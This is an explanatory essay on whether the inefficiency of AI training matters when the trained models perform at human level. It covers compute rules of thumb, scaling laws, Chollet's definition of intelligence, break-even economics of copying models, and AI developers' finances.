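# Does It Matter That AI Learns Inefficiently if the Trained System Performs at Human Level?

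## Learning a skill and using it: the background

A person can learn to write a working computer program from a few books and some months of practice. A large language model, which is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece, can also write a working program, but only after its developers have trained it on trillions of words. The essayist and interviewer Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token, the unit of text these models process, is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens would fill about seven million books of ordinary length.

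People who study AI disagree about what this inefficiency implies. Some think the waste matters only to the developer, because someone who wants a program written cares whether it works, and the model's training has already been paid for. Others take the waste as a sign that the model lacks something, and expect the lack to show as soon as the work involves a situation that nobody trained the model for. Both views rely on a distinction between learning a skill and using it, which is unusually sharp in present-day AI systems.

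### Training and inference

A language model's skill is stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Large models have from billions to more than a trillion of them. Training sets the parameters, and inference is running the finished model on a task with the parameters fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, describes a typical training run as starting with collecting and cleaning text, followed by several rounds of training.

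In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The loss measures the model's error and falls as the model assigns more probability to real text. Developers can use so much text because nobody has to label it; the correct answer is the next token. The result is a general predictor of text whose parameters encode a good deal of grammar, fact and programming convention.

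Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it responds to an instruction instead of continuing it. They usually add a round of training that fits its answers to human preferences. For subjects in which a machine can check the result, chiefly mathematics and programming, they also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn reward. The model generates several attempts at a problem. An automatic checker runs the code or compares the final answer, and gives each attempt a reward of plus or minus one. The algorithm then shifts the parameters towards the attempts that did better than the rest of their group. By Patel's account, the model produces hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

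After training, the developer stops adjusting the model's parameters. The model is now a file, terabytes in size for the leading ones, and anyone who has it can copy it onto as many machines as they can pay for. Every copy starts with the full skill of the original. Examples or instructions in a prompt can still change the model's answers, which researchers call in-context learning, but they don't change the parameters. The standard process does not include continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Human workers, by contrast, keep learning as they use their skills. A programmer in her tenth year is still learning her job, and her employer cannot copy her skills when she leaves.

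### What the two stages cost

Two rules of thumb give the computation that each stage requires. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, and count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. Then:

training ≈ 6ND FLOP in total

inference ≈ 2N FLOP per token

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived both figures by counting operations in the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. To process one token, the network multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter and 2N in all. This is the forward pass, and it is all that inference requires. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. The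 backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N for each of the D training tokens. Training therefore takes as much computation as running the finished model on three times as many tokens. A model trained on ten trillion tokens would have to process thirty trillion in use before inference had taken as much computation as training.

The rules are approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, gives the usual range of the factor 6 as 5 to 8. The simple count also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this extra work equals the 2N term once the text is about twelve times as long as the network is wide. For a network that represents each token by 8,000 numbers, the total work is therefore twice what the rule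 gives at around 100,000 tokens.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process any given token, so N should count only those parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Processing a token therefore takes about 10^11 FLOP, rather than the 3 × 10^12 that the model's full size would suggest. Reinforcement learning takes additional compute because the model has to generate the attempts before the algorithm can use them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two forward passes to the usual training compute, one to generate an attempt and one to run a reference model over it, for a total of about 10N FLOP per token of an attempt.

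### Four quantities behind the word "efficient"

People arguing about whether AI is efficient often conflate four quantities. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Training compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to reach that level. Compute per use is how much computation the finished system uses each time it does a task. For a language model, this is roughly 2N operations per token processed, where N is the number of parameters, so a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses more compute per task than its size alone implies. Quality of performance is how well the system does the task. A trained system that matches a competent person on a stated set of tasks can be described as performing human-level inference, however it acquired the skill.

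The first two can conflict. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss on fewer tokens, so a developer short of text can compensate by adding parameters, but each token then takes more computation to process. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and text. They trained their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. Developers now deliberately depart from this rule. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, because, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, a small model trained on far more text than the rule recommends still reaches a low loss and needs little computation to run.

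A comparison of these two designs shows how far learning and use can come apart. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 400 trained models that predicts the loss from N and D:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the error that no model could remove, and the other two shrink as the model and the training text grow. If a developer trains a model of each design on the same kind of text, the formulas give the following.

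| | Larger model, less text | Smaller model, more text |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training cost (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Cost per token in use (2N) | 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.95 |

The smaller model needs eleven times as much text and a fifth more computation to reach almost the same loss, but it then uses about a ninth of the computation per token. After users have run about 1.1 trillion tokens through it, it has saved as much computation as its extra training required. The losses are predictions for a hypothetical pair of models (the real Llama 3 trained on different text, divided into tokens differently), and a low loss is only an indirect sign of usefulness. The computation figures, though, come from simple multiplication. Both models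 learn far less efficiently than a person who learned from a few books. Yet the smaller one needs only 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 1,000-token program, and the computation used to train it could have produced 45 billion such programs.

More recent models can also perform similarly while using very different amounts of computation per use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a new base model, one that has only been pre-trained, performs about as well as V4-Pro's base model while activating at most 16 billion parameters per token, about a third as many. DeepSeek credits part of the gain to better selection of training text.

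### Skill, intelligence and what is really in dispute

François Chollet, then at Google, made the best-known case for putting the efficiency of learning first in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that AI researchers were wrong to treat a high score against people at chess or video games as a step towards general intelligence. A developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge to build in by hand, can give a system any level of skill at a task. Chollet's extreme case is a table that stores a suitable action for a dense sample of the situations in a video game. In each new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data, the table plays that game well but is no closer to playing any other game.

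Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes:

(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before training starts. Chollet takes the shortest adequate solution to the task and measures what share of it the untrained system already supplies. Experience is the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step of training. If one learner absorbs a lesson in ten steps and another needs a hundred, all hundred count against the slower one. Generalization difficulty measures how far good behaviour after training must differ from the simplest behaviour that would have succeeded during training. The full definition weights each task by its value and averages over all tasks.

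This scheme separates the learner from what it produces. In Chollet's example, the "intelligent system" is the algorithm that builds and trains a neural network, and the trained network, running in inference mode, is a "skill program", which has skill but no intelligence. A deployed language model could thus do the work of an excellent programmer while the process that made it scored poorly, because the score is lower when learning takes more experience. Chollet also listed computation during training and computation in use as kinds of efficiency that could be added to the definition, the latter for settings where training data is plentiful and running the system is expensive.

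Part of the dispute is over the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI of human breadth. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many definitions by whether they require a system that can do tasks or one that can learn them. OpenAI's definition, based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is about doing tasks, while Chollet's is about learning them.

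People who start from different ends of this scale can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, that it does. A reader of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their reply to the complaint about sample efficiency, which is that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who needed one year. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could also give all the right answers, and nobody would call it intelligent. Chollet could accept both points without changing his view, and he did not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary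 written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but grants that this efficiency is one of its manifestations.

The choice of definition does not settle which tasks these systems will be able to do. Chollet granted that performance on a task is the right measure if doing that task, as first specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. He argued that it falls short where the system must cope with situations its makers did not plan for, or with a task that changes. Much human work seems to be like this. A new employee has to learn a firm's undocumented habits within weeks, from a handful of cases, and someone who learns them slowly does the job badly in the meantime. In such work poor sample efficiency lowers performance itself, so the first of the four quantities is not independent of the fourth. How much work is of this kind,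 and how far in-context learning can make up for fixed parameters, are empirical questions.

The question therefore has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is whether systems that learn inefficiently can be very valuable. The answer is yes if many worthwhile tasks are common enough to train for in advance and the trained system is cheap to run. Even writers who want AI to learn better tend to accept this. Goldfeder and colleagues want the whole field to aim for fast adaptation, yet they hold that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general. Patel, who doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years, takes AI companies' revenues as evidence that adding common tasks to the training data is enormously valuable.

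The strong form of the question is whether such systems can do everything that people do. The answer is yes only if, for every task, the training material exists, someone can produce it before the work begins, or the model can learn what it lacks while working. A single important kind of work that meets none of these conditions would make the answer no, but would not change the answer to the weak form. Patel regards the amount of such work as a fact about jobs more than about AI, and he counts software engineering among the occupations in which people face problems far from the training data every day.

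## The argument that only the trained system's performance matters

The case for ignoring how a model learned rests on four premises:

1. The value of a worker or a machine comes from the tasks it gets done.
2. Anyone who holds a trained model can copy it, and each further copy costs only what it takes to run.
3. Developers can afford the one-time cost of training and can obtain the data that training requires.
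4. Training can bring a model to human-level inference even if the model learns far less efficiently than a person.

If all four premises hold for some kind of work, and there is enough of that work, a developer can profitably automate it no matter how inefficiently the model learned. Critics mostly attack the last two premises, doubting that training data exists for every kind of work and that a slow learner can match people in jobs that keep changing. Hardly anyone denies that employers pay for results or that software is easy to copy, though both claims need some qualification.

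### Birds and planes

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave an influential defence of this position in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He compares a debate between "Shorty", who expects human-level AI soon, and "Longs", who does not, with one the same two might have had about flying machines in the late 1800s. Longs objects that brains learn faster and from less data than artificial networks, and that nobody knows why. In the older debate, he objects that birds can soar long distances without flapping, and that nobody knows how. Longs was right about the birds, but engineers built planes anyway. Kokotajlo's research assistant collected figures on early engines, which show that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo argues that as engines improve further, even crude and wasteful designs will fly.

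The argument's central claim is that evolution would have made brains learn efficiently whether or not useful AI requires efficient learning. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, could do everything useful that a person does. Evolution would still have favoured a smaller brain that learned faster, because a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give an animal more chances to die before it reproduced. A developer with a data centre doesn't face these problems. The efficiency of brains is therefore very weak evidence that useful AI is hard to build.

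Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who cites a property of the brain as an obstacle must show that useful AI needs the property and that developers will not find a way to supply it fairly soon. He applies this test to data efficiency. The bad version of the argument is that a person who learned as inefficiently as current AI would be severely disabled, so advanced AI must be far away. Kokotajlo replies that planes work even though a bird that wasted as much energy as a plane would also be disabled and would probably die quickly.

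Kokotajlo then built a stronger version of the sceptics' argument. Call-centre work and truck driving supply plenty of data, but AI that did only such jobs would not transform the world. Transformative AI would have to manage corporations, lead armies or design new chips. A slow learner in one of those roles would make many damaging mistakes before it had enough experience, and by then the world might have changed and made its skills obsolete. Larger networks do learn from less data, but the trend is too shallow for networks a few orders of magnitude larger to reach human efficiency, and researchers have already looked for better methods for decades. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had not checked its claims and thought some of them were false. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight required a bird's energy efficiency,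 or that learning to control a plane in the air would take decades.

The analogy with flight understates the case for AI in one respect, because a plane wastes fuel on every flight, whereas a developer pays for a model's inefficient learning once. But planes don't have to land on a branch or feed themselves as birds do, so the history of flight supports the claim that wasteful machines can be very useful, and gives little support to the claim that they can do everything their natural counterparts do. Kokotajlo himself called the precedent weak evidence and wanted someone to check whether other inventions with a biological model had followed the same course.

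Events since 2021 have weakened part of the sceptics' better argument. The work with enough training data turned out to include a good deal of programming, which is very different from call-centre work. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, suggest that AI companies' revenue surged this year partly because capable coding agents arrived in late 2025. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) Programming is still quite different from running a corporation, though, and the range of work with enough training data may or may not keep growing.

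### The learner who had to read all of GitHub

Dwarkesh Patel illustrates the economic side of the argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He imagines a person with a learning disability who cannot become a competent programmer without first reading every public project on GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. Training this person would make no sense, because they would reach retirement age early in their education and, even if fully trained, could work on only one project at a time. A developer can train a model with the same handicap on all that code in one large run and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Patel concludes that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make money.

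A short calculation shows when he is right. Let F be the one-time cost of training a model for some job. Let w be the value of the work that a competent person does in that job in a year, and let c be the cost of running the model for long enough to do the same amount of work. Each worker-year of work that the model does then yields a gain of w − c, and n worker-years yield n(w − c) − F after the cost of training. The training has paid for itself when

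n = F / (w − c)

If F is 10 million dollars, w is 80,000 and c is 10,000, the break-even point is 10,000,000 / 70,000, or about 143 worker-years. A worker-year is an amount of work, so 143 copies could do it in a year, or 1,430 copies in about five weeks. Patel's slow human learner can't be copied. If that person's education had cost 10 million dollars, a forty-year career producing the same 70,000 a year would recover only 2.8 million.

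The average cost of a worker-year is c + F/n, so training adds less to it as n grows. At the break-even point the average is 80,000 dollars, of which training accounts for 70,000. After 10,000 worker-years the average is 11,000, of which training accounts for 1,000. At that scale, cutting the training budget to a tenth would save 900 dollars per worker-year, while halving the running cost would save 5,000. If the running cost were above 80,000, no improvement in learning would make the model worth using. For work that exists in large amounts, the efficiency of the trained system therefore matters far more than the efficiency of its training. F matters a great deal for a job that only twenty people in the world do, because the model would need seven years to break even.

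The formula adds up everyone's gains, but the developer collects only part of them. If competition pushes the price of a worker-year down to 15,000 dollars, the developer earns 5,000 on each and customers keep the other 65,000. The developer then has to sell 2,000 worker-years, fourteen times as many, to recover the same 10 million. It can therefore go bankrupt even if the technology's total benefits far exceed its training cost.

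The calculation also treats a worker-year in the distant future as equal to one today, but customers abandon a model when a better one appears. If the model sells for one year, it has to do the work of 143 workers throughout that year, or 286 if it sells for only six months. Six months is a realistic guess. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80 per cent of the revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes from models no more than six months old. Some of that reflects growth, because a company whose sales are multiplying will have made most of them recently. But customers do switch to newer models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a breakdown of companies' spending on Anthropic models in July 2026, compiled by the payments company Ramp from its customers' bills. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November that You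 and Bye associate with the take-off in coding agents, accounted for 0.7 per cent of that spending, while Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 per cent.

When a developer retires a model, it can still use the training data, the practice problems and the knowledge of what worked to build the successor, so part of F lasts longer than the model does. The computation does not carry over in the same way unless the developer builds the new model by continuing to train the old one.

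### What customers pay for

The market strongly supports the premise that value comes from tasks done. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to twelve months) was 105 billion dollars in August 2026, up from 30 billion at the start of the year, according to You and Bye. No customer's bill depends on how many tokens the model needed in training. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which examines the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, reports that 11,900 businesses now spend more than 100,000 dollars a year with the company, up from 950 in September 2025. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these customers can leave whenever they like. They are presumably paying, then, for what the model does now.

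However, revenue is a poor measure of how much of a job the model does. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to the summary in *Our latest work*. One research group's tasks are a small sample, but the result suggests that much of the spending is on help with parts of a job, and somebody has to check the output and do the rest. The formula should include the cost of that person's time. If the model does 80,000 dollars' worth of work but needs a quarter of a worker's attention, costing 20,000, the gain per worker-year falls from 70,000 to 50,000 and the break-even point rises from 143 to 200. The argument still holds as long as checking the work takes much less time than doing it.

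Employers also pay for what people will be able to do later. A firm hires a trainee at a loss because it expects her to learn its systems and clients, and by her third year she may be the only person who understands the billing. This fits the premise if "tasks done" includes the work she does that year. But then the model's performance on the day of purchase is the wrong thing to measure, because its parameters are fixed while the trainee keeps learning.

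### What a copy costs

Copying a model's file is nearly free. Running the copy takes chips, and the hardware that a developer needs for training turns out to be enough for a very large number of copies. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. If the training lasts t seconds, the hardware performs 6ND/t operations per second. One copy that processes r tokens per second needs 2Nr. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the number of copies that the same hardware can run:

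copies ≈ 3D / (r × t)

The number of parameters cancels out. With 15 trillion training tokens, three months of training and ten tokens per second for each copy, the result is about 580,000 copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023: the chips that trained it could have run about 300,000 copies, each producing ten words per second.

The formula also has a consequence that Patel's example only hints at. The number of copies is proportional to D, the amount of text the model needed. If a model could learn the same skills in the same three months from a thousandth of the text, its developer would need a thousandth of the hardware, which could run only 580 copies. A wasteful learner obliges its developer to build an enormous computer, and the computer is then available to put the learner to work. (The more efficient developer could of course spend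 the savings on more chips, and would be better off.)

These figures are too high in practice, because chips are less efficient at generating text one token at a time than at training on whole documents at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* therefore makes a separate estimate based on the supply of memory chips, one of the main constraints on generating text. By that estimate, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the leading models, or billions on efficient open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

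So developers can make many copies, but each costs money to run, and two trends push that cost in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes how performance that only the leading models could offer becomes available on a consumer's own graphics card within a year. Meanwhile, people are using models for longer tasks, which raises the cost. Quartz (2026) describes a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which agents working on programming tasks consumed about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat or questions about code. An agent repeatedly plans, calls a tool and reads the result, and it may do this for hours.

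Demand has grown faster than costs have fallen. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest data-centre owners planned to invest nearly 700 billion dollars this year. In a shortage, an extra copy costs more than its electricity and its share of the chips, because it displaces a copy that another customer would have paid for. The premise is still sound for work worth 80,000 dollars a year, but it is weaker for work that is worth little or that takes a model a very large number of tokens.

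### Spending more on training to run more cheaply

Developers can also choose how to divide the cost between training and use. One way is overtraining, which means training a small model on far more text than would minimise the cost of training. The 8-billion-parameter design in the last section's comparison is an example.

Training a smaller model on more text saves compute only up to a point. According to the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, halving that model to 4 billion parameters while keeping the loss the same would require about 265 trillion tokens and nine times as much training compute. The smaller model would save 8 billion operations on each token in use, so users would have to run about 700 trillion tokens through it to offset the extra training. The earlier step, from 70 billion parameters to 8 billion, required 1.1 trillion. Below about 2.5 billion parameters, no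 amount of text would keep the loss the same. These numbers extrapolate well beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and only the general pattern is reliable: the first reductions in size take relatively little extra training compute, but later ones quickly take too much to be practical.

Distillation is another way to make the same trade. The developer first trains a large, capable model, then has it produce answers and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. The developer pays for two training runs and for the large model's answers, but users run only the small model. Cheap copying also has a drawback for the developer, because a competitor can use distillation to copy part of a model's skill without having its file, and so avoid much of the original cost. Patel points out that anyone can collect a model's answers through the service its developer sells. He thinks this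 helps explain why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, an estimate he takes from Epoch AI.

Other techniques shift computation the opposite way, from training to use. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, produce many answers and have a checker pick the best, or search through sequences of moves as a chess program does. Each method lets a less trained model match a better one by using more computation per task. That makes sense for a single hard problem, but over a billion routine ones the extra computation adds up, so more training is the better choice.

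### Why doubling the chips can more than double the output

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, used this trade to model how output grows with compute. In their model, a developer uses an amount of compute T for training and I for inference, and f(T, I) is the resulting output, such as lines of code of a given quality. They make two assumptions.

The first assumption is that a given model's output is proportional to inference compute, so twice as many copies do twice as much work. Then f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute from a model with training T.

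The second is that the developer can exchange one kind of compute for the other at a constant rate. Dividing training compute by any factor x leaves output unchanged if inference compute rises by a factor of x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

Here c is an exponent, not the running cost in the break-even formula. If c is 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much compute when it runs to produce the same output. Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

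The exchange works for any x, so we can set x = T. Then f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first assumption. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

A developer that doubles its chips can double both T and I, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Economists call this increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output. In Epoch's example, where c = 1, a developer uses 10^26 operations for training and another 10^26 for inference. Doubling only the inference doubles the output because twice as many copies are running, and doubling only the training has the same effect because each copy does more with the same compute. Doubling both gives four times the output for twice the total compute.

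A company doesn't get the same benefit from doubling its human staff. Each new worker has to be educated separately, and the new workers are no better at the job than the existing ones. Human economies do get increasing returns from innovation, because more researchers produce better technology for everyone to use. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI benefits from both innovation and copying.

The formula also implies how a developer should divide its budget, although Epoch does not discuss this. For a fixed total of T + I, output is greatest when T/I = c. With c near 1, a developer should spend about as much on training as on running the trained system. Heavy spending on training is then a sensible choice, not evidence of a problem.

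Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that in practice the exchange works over only a few factors of ten, after which more of one kind of compute cannot make up for less of the other. But they show that increasing returns do not require an unlimited exchange. Suppose it works only while the ratio of training to inference stays within certain bounds. A developer can cut training by a small factor h, raise inference by h^c to keep output constant, and then switch off copies until the ratio returns to its starting value. The developer now has 1/h as much of each kind of compute and 1/h^(1+c) as much output. Reversing these steps multiplies each kind of compute by h and output by h^(1+c), so returns increase while the ratio stays within the bounds.

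Even this cannot continue for ever. A computer cannot produce a new token with less than about one operation, so at some point further training stops making each copy more productive. Epoch illustrates the difficulty, perhaps without meaning to, in a simplified economy where AI makes computer chips and all the chips go into making more chips. If K is the stock of chips and half of them do training, then with c = 1 the growth rates are

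dK/dt = K × T / 2 and dT/dt = K / 2

Starting from K = T = 1, these equations have an exact solution, T = tan((t + π)/4), and both quantities become infinite when t reaches π, which doesn't happen in any real economy. Epoch describes many of the assumptions as unrealistic, including that chips never wear out and that a million more AI workers are always as useful as the last million. The model does establish that growth tends to accelerate over some number of doublings, but nobody knows how many.

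Falling prices are a more immediate limit. The model measures output by quantity, such as lines of code, and omits the effect of greater supply on price. If doubling the chips quadruples the amount of code but cuts the price per line to a third, revenue rises by only a third. That may be good for people who need software, but it makes the next doubling harder to finance.

### What companies spend and earn

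Companies' accounts provide a rough test of whether revenue from use covers the cost of training, but few companies report training costs separately from the costs of running their models. The most recent breakdown for any leading developer covers 2025 and comes from Epoch AI, which combined press reports about Anthropic with the share prospectuses of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures are in millions of dollars.

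| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Training divided by inference | 1.5 | 3.7 | 20 |

Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai all earned more from their models than they spent on running them. Anthropic's surplus of 1.8 billion dollars covered 44 per cent of its training compute, though Epoch calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. MiniMax and Z.ai covered about a tenth of theirs. This difference fits the break-even formula, because a developer with few users has to spread its costs over few worker-years. At the values of w and c used earlier, 4.1 billion dollars of training would pay for itself after about 59,000 worker-years, roughly a year's work by the workforce of one large company.

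Anthropic's position has since changed a great deal. The table's figures are in billions of dollars, and compute includes both training and inference. I calculated the first quarter of 2026 by subtracting Tully's second-quarter figures from the prospectus's half-year totals, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Third-quarter revenue comes from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and third-quarter compute is Josh You's estimate in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026).

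| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.8 | nearly 10 | about 1.7 |

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers were paying twice the combined cost of its inference and training. The company also has other costs, and by standard accounting it made an operating loss of 693 million dollars over the first half of the year. On the adjusted measure that Tully reports, which excludes several items such as paying staff in shares, it made an operating profit of 1.62 billion dollars over the same period. The adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 per cent. The widely reported net loss of 80 billion dollars came mostly from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares,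 which did not involve spending money.

OpenAI has not reached this point. It spent 34 billion dollars in 2025, according to audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Its revenue that year was 13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about 50 billion to compute alone for 2026, roughly triple the amount for 2025. Forkast, citing Bloomberg, puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at 6.7 billion, and You and Bye put its annualized revenue in August at more than 40 billion. Comparisons with Anthropic are inexact, because when a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only its own share. The Information's *OpenAI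 Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to use up 45 billion dollars of cash in 2026 and another 40 billion in 2027.

Losses of this size do not refute the argument, because a growing company pays for its next model with income from its current one. Suppose a model costs 1 billion dollars to train and earns 2 billion more than its running costs over the following year, while its developer spends 4 billion on a successor. The developer reports a loss of 2 billion for that year, even though the first model earned back twice its training cost. Josh You estimates that compute spending is growing about this fast, fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

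The same example can support a less comfortable conclusion, that training is a recurring cost. If customers leave within months for whichever model is best, the developer has to train a successor just to keep its existing revenue. It then has to subtract training costs every year to know whether its business makes money. Anthropic met this stricter test in its second and third quarters, when its revenue exceeded all its compute costs, including whatever it spent on its next models, but OpenAI did not meet it in 2025.

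Both companies have also committed to costs far into the future. Anthropic's prospectus lists seven infrastructure contracts worth 630 billion dollars, by Tully's count, and the company has to pay for 70 per cent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July investor presentation put OpenAI's projected compute bill at 856 billion, up from the 600 billion it gave in February. In the break-even formula, a developer pays running costs only when a copy does some work, but contracts like these turn much of that spending into another fixed cost. If customers used half the capacity that a developer had reserved, the compute for each worker-year they used would cost about twice as much.

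## How much less efficiently AI learns than people

The one-time training cost F in the break-even formula depends partly on how much material a model needs to learn a job, and people need far less. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person learns language from nearly a million times less text than a leading model. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the raw counts differ enormously but argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. Some of its corrections are much more convincing than others.

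### Counting words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day, that makes 197 million words in 18 years. This is about 260 million tokens, which Patel rounds to 200 million. Other estimates are similar. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper bound by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million for the average person of college age.

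According to the LessWrong post, developers trained recent open models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's estimate for a person. At the top of his range for the leading laboratories, in the hundreds of trillions of tokens, a model's training data would be a million times what a person takes in. An error of a factor of two or three in the estimate for a person would make little difference to the comparison.

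These ratios compare how much text models and people take in, but not how much they learn from it. A leading model knows more chemistry, case law and Portuguese than any one person, and some of its training text went into that breadth. A fairer comparison is how much text a model needs to match people at something every child learns, such as grammar. BLiMP, a common test, presents pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and a model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people's pooled judgments score 96 per cent. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that a model with 410 million parameters scored 80.5 per cent after training on about 300 billion tokens.

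Models learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. But models trained on 100 million words or less do not consistently reach human level on any test of syntax. The gap in efficiency is therefore modest if the standard is rough competence, but very large if models must also eliminate the last few mistakes.

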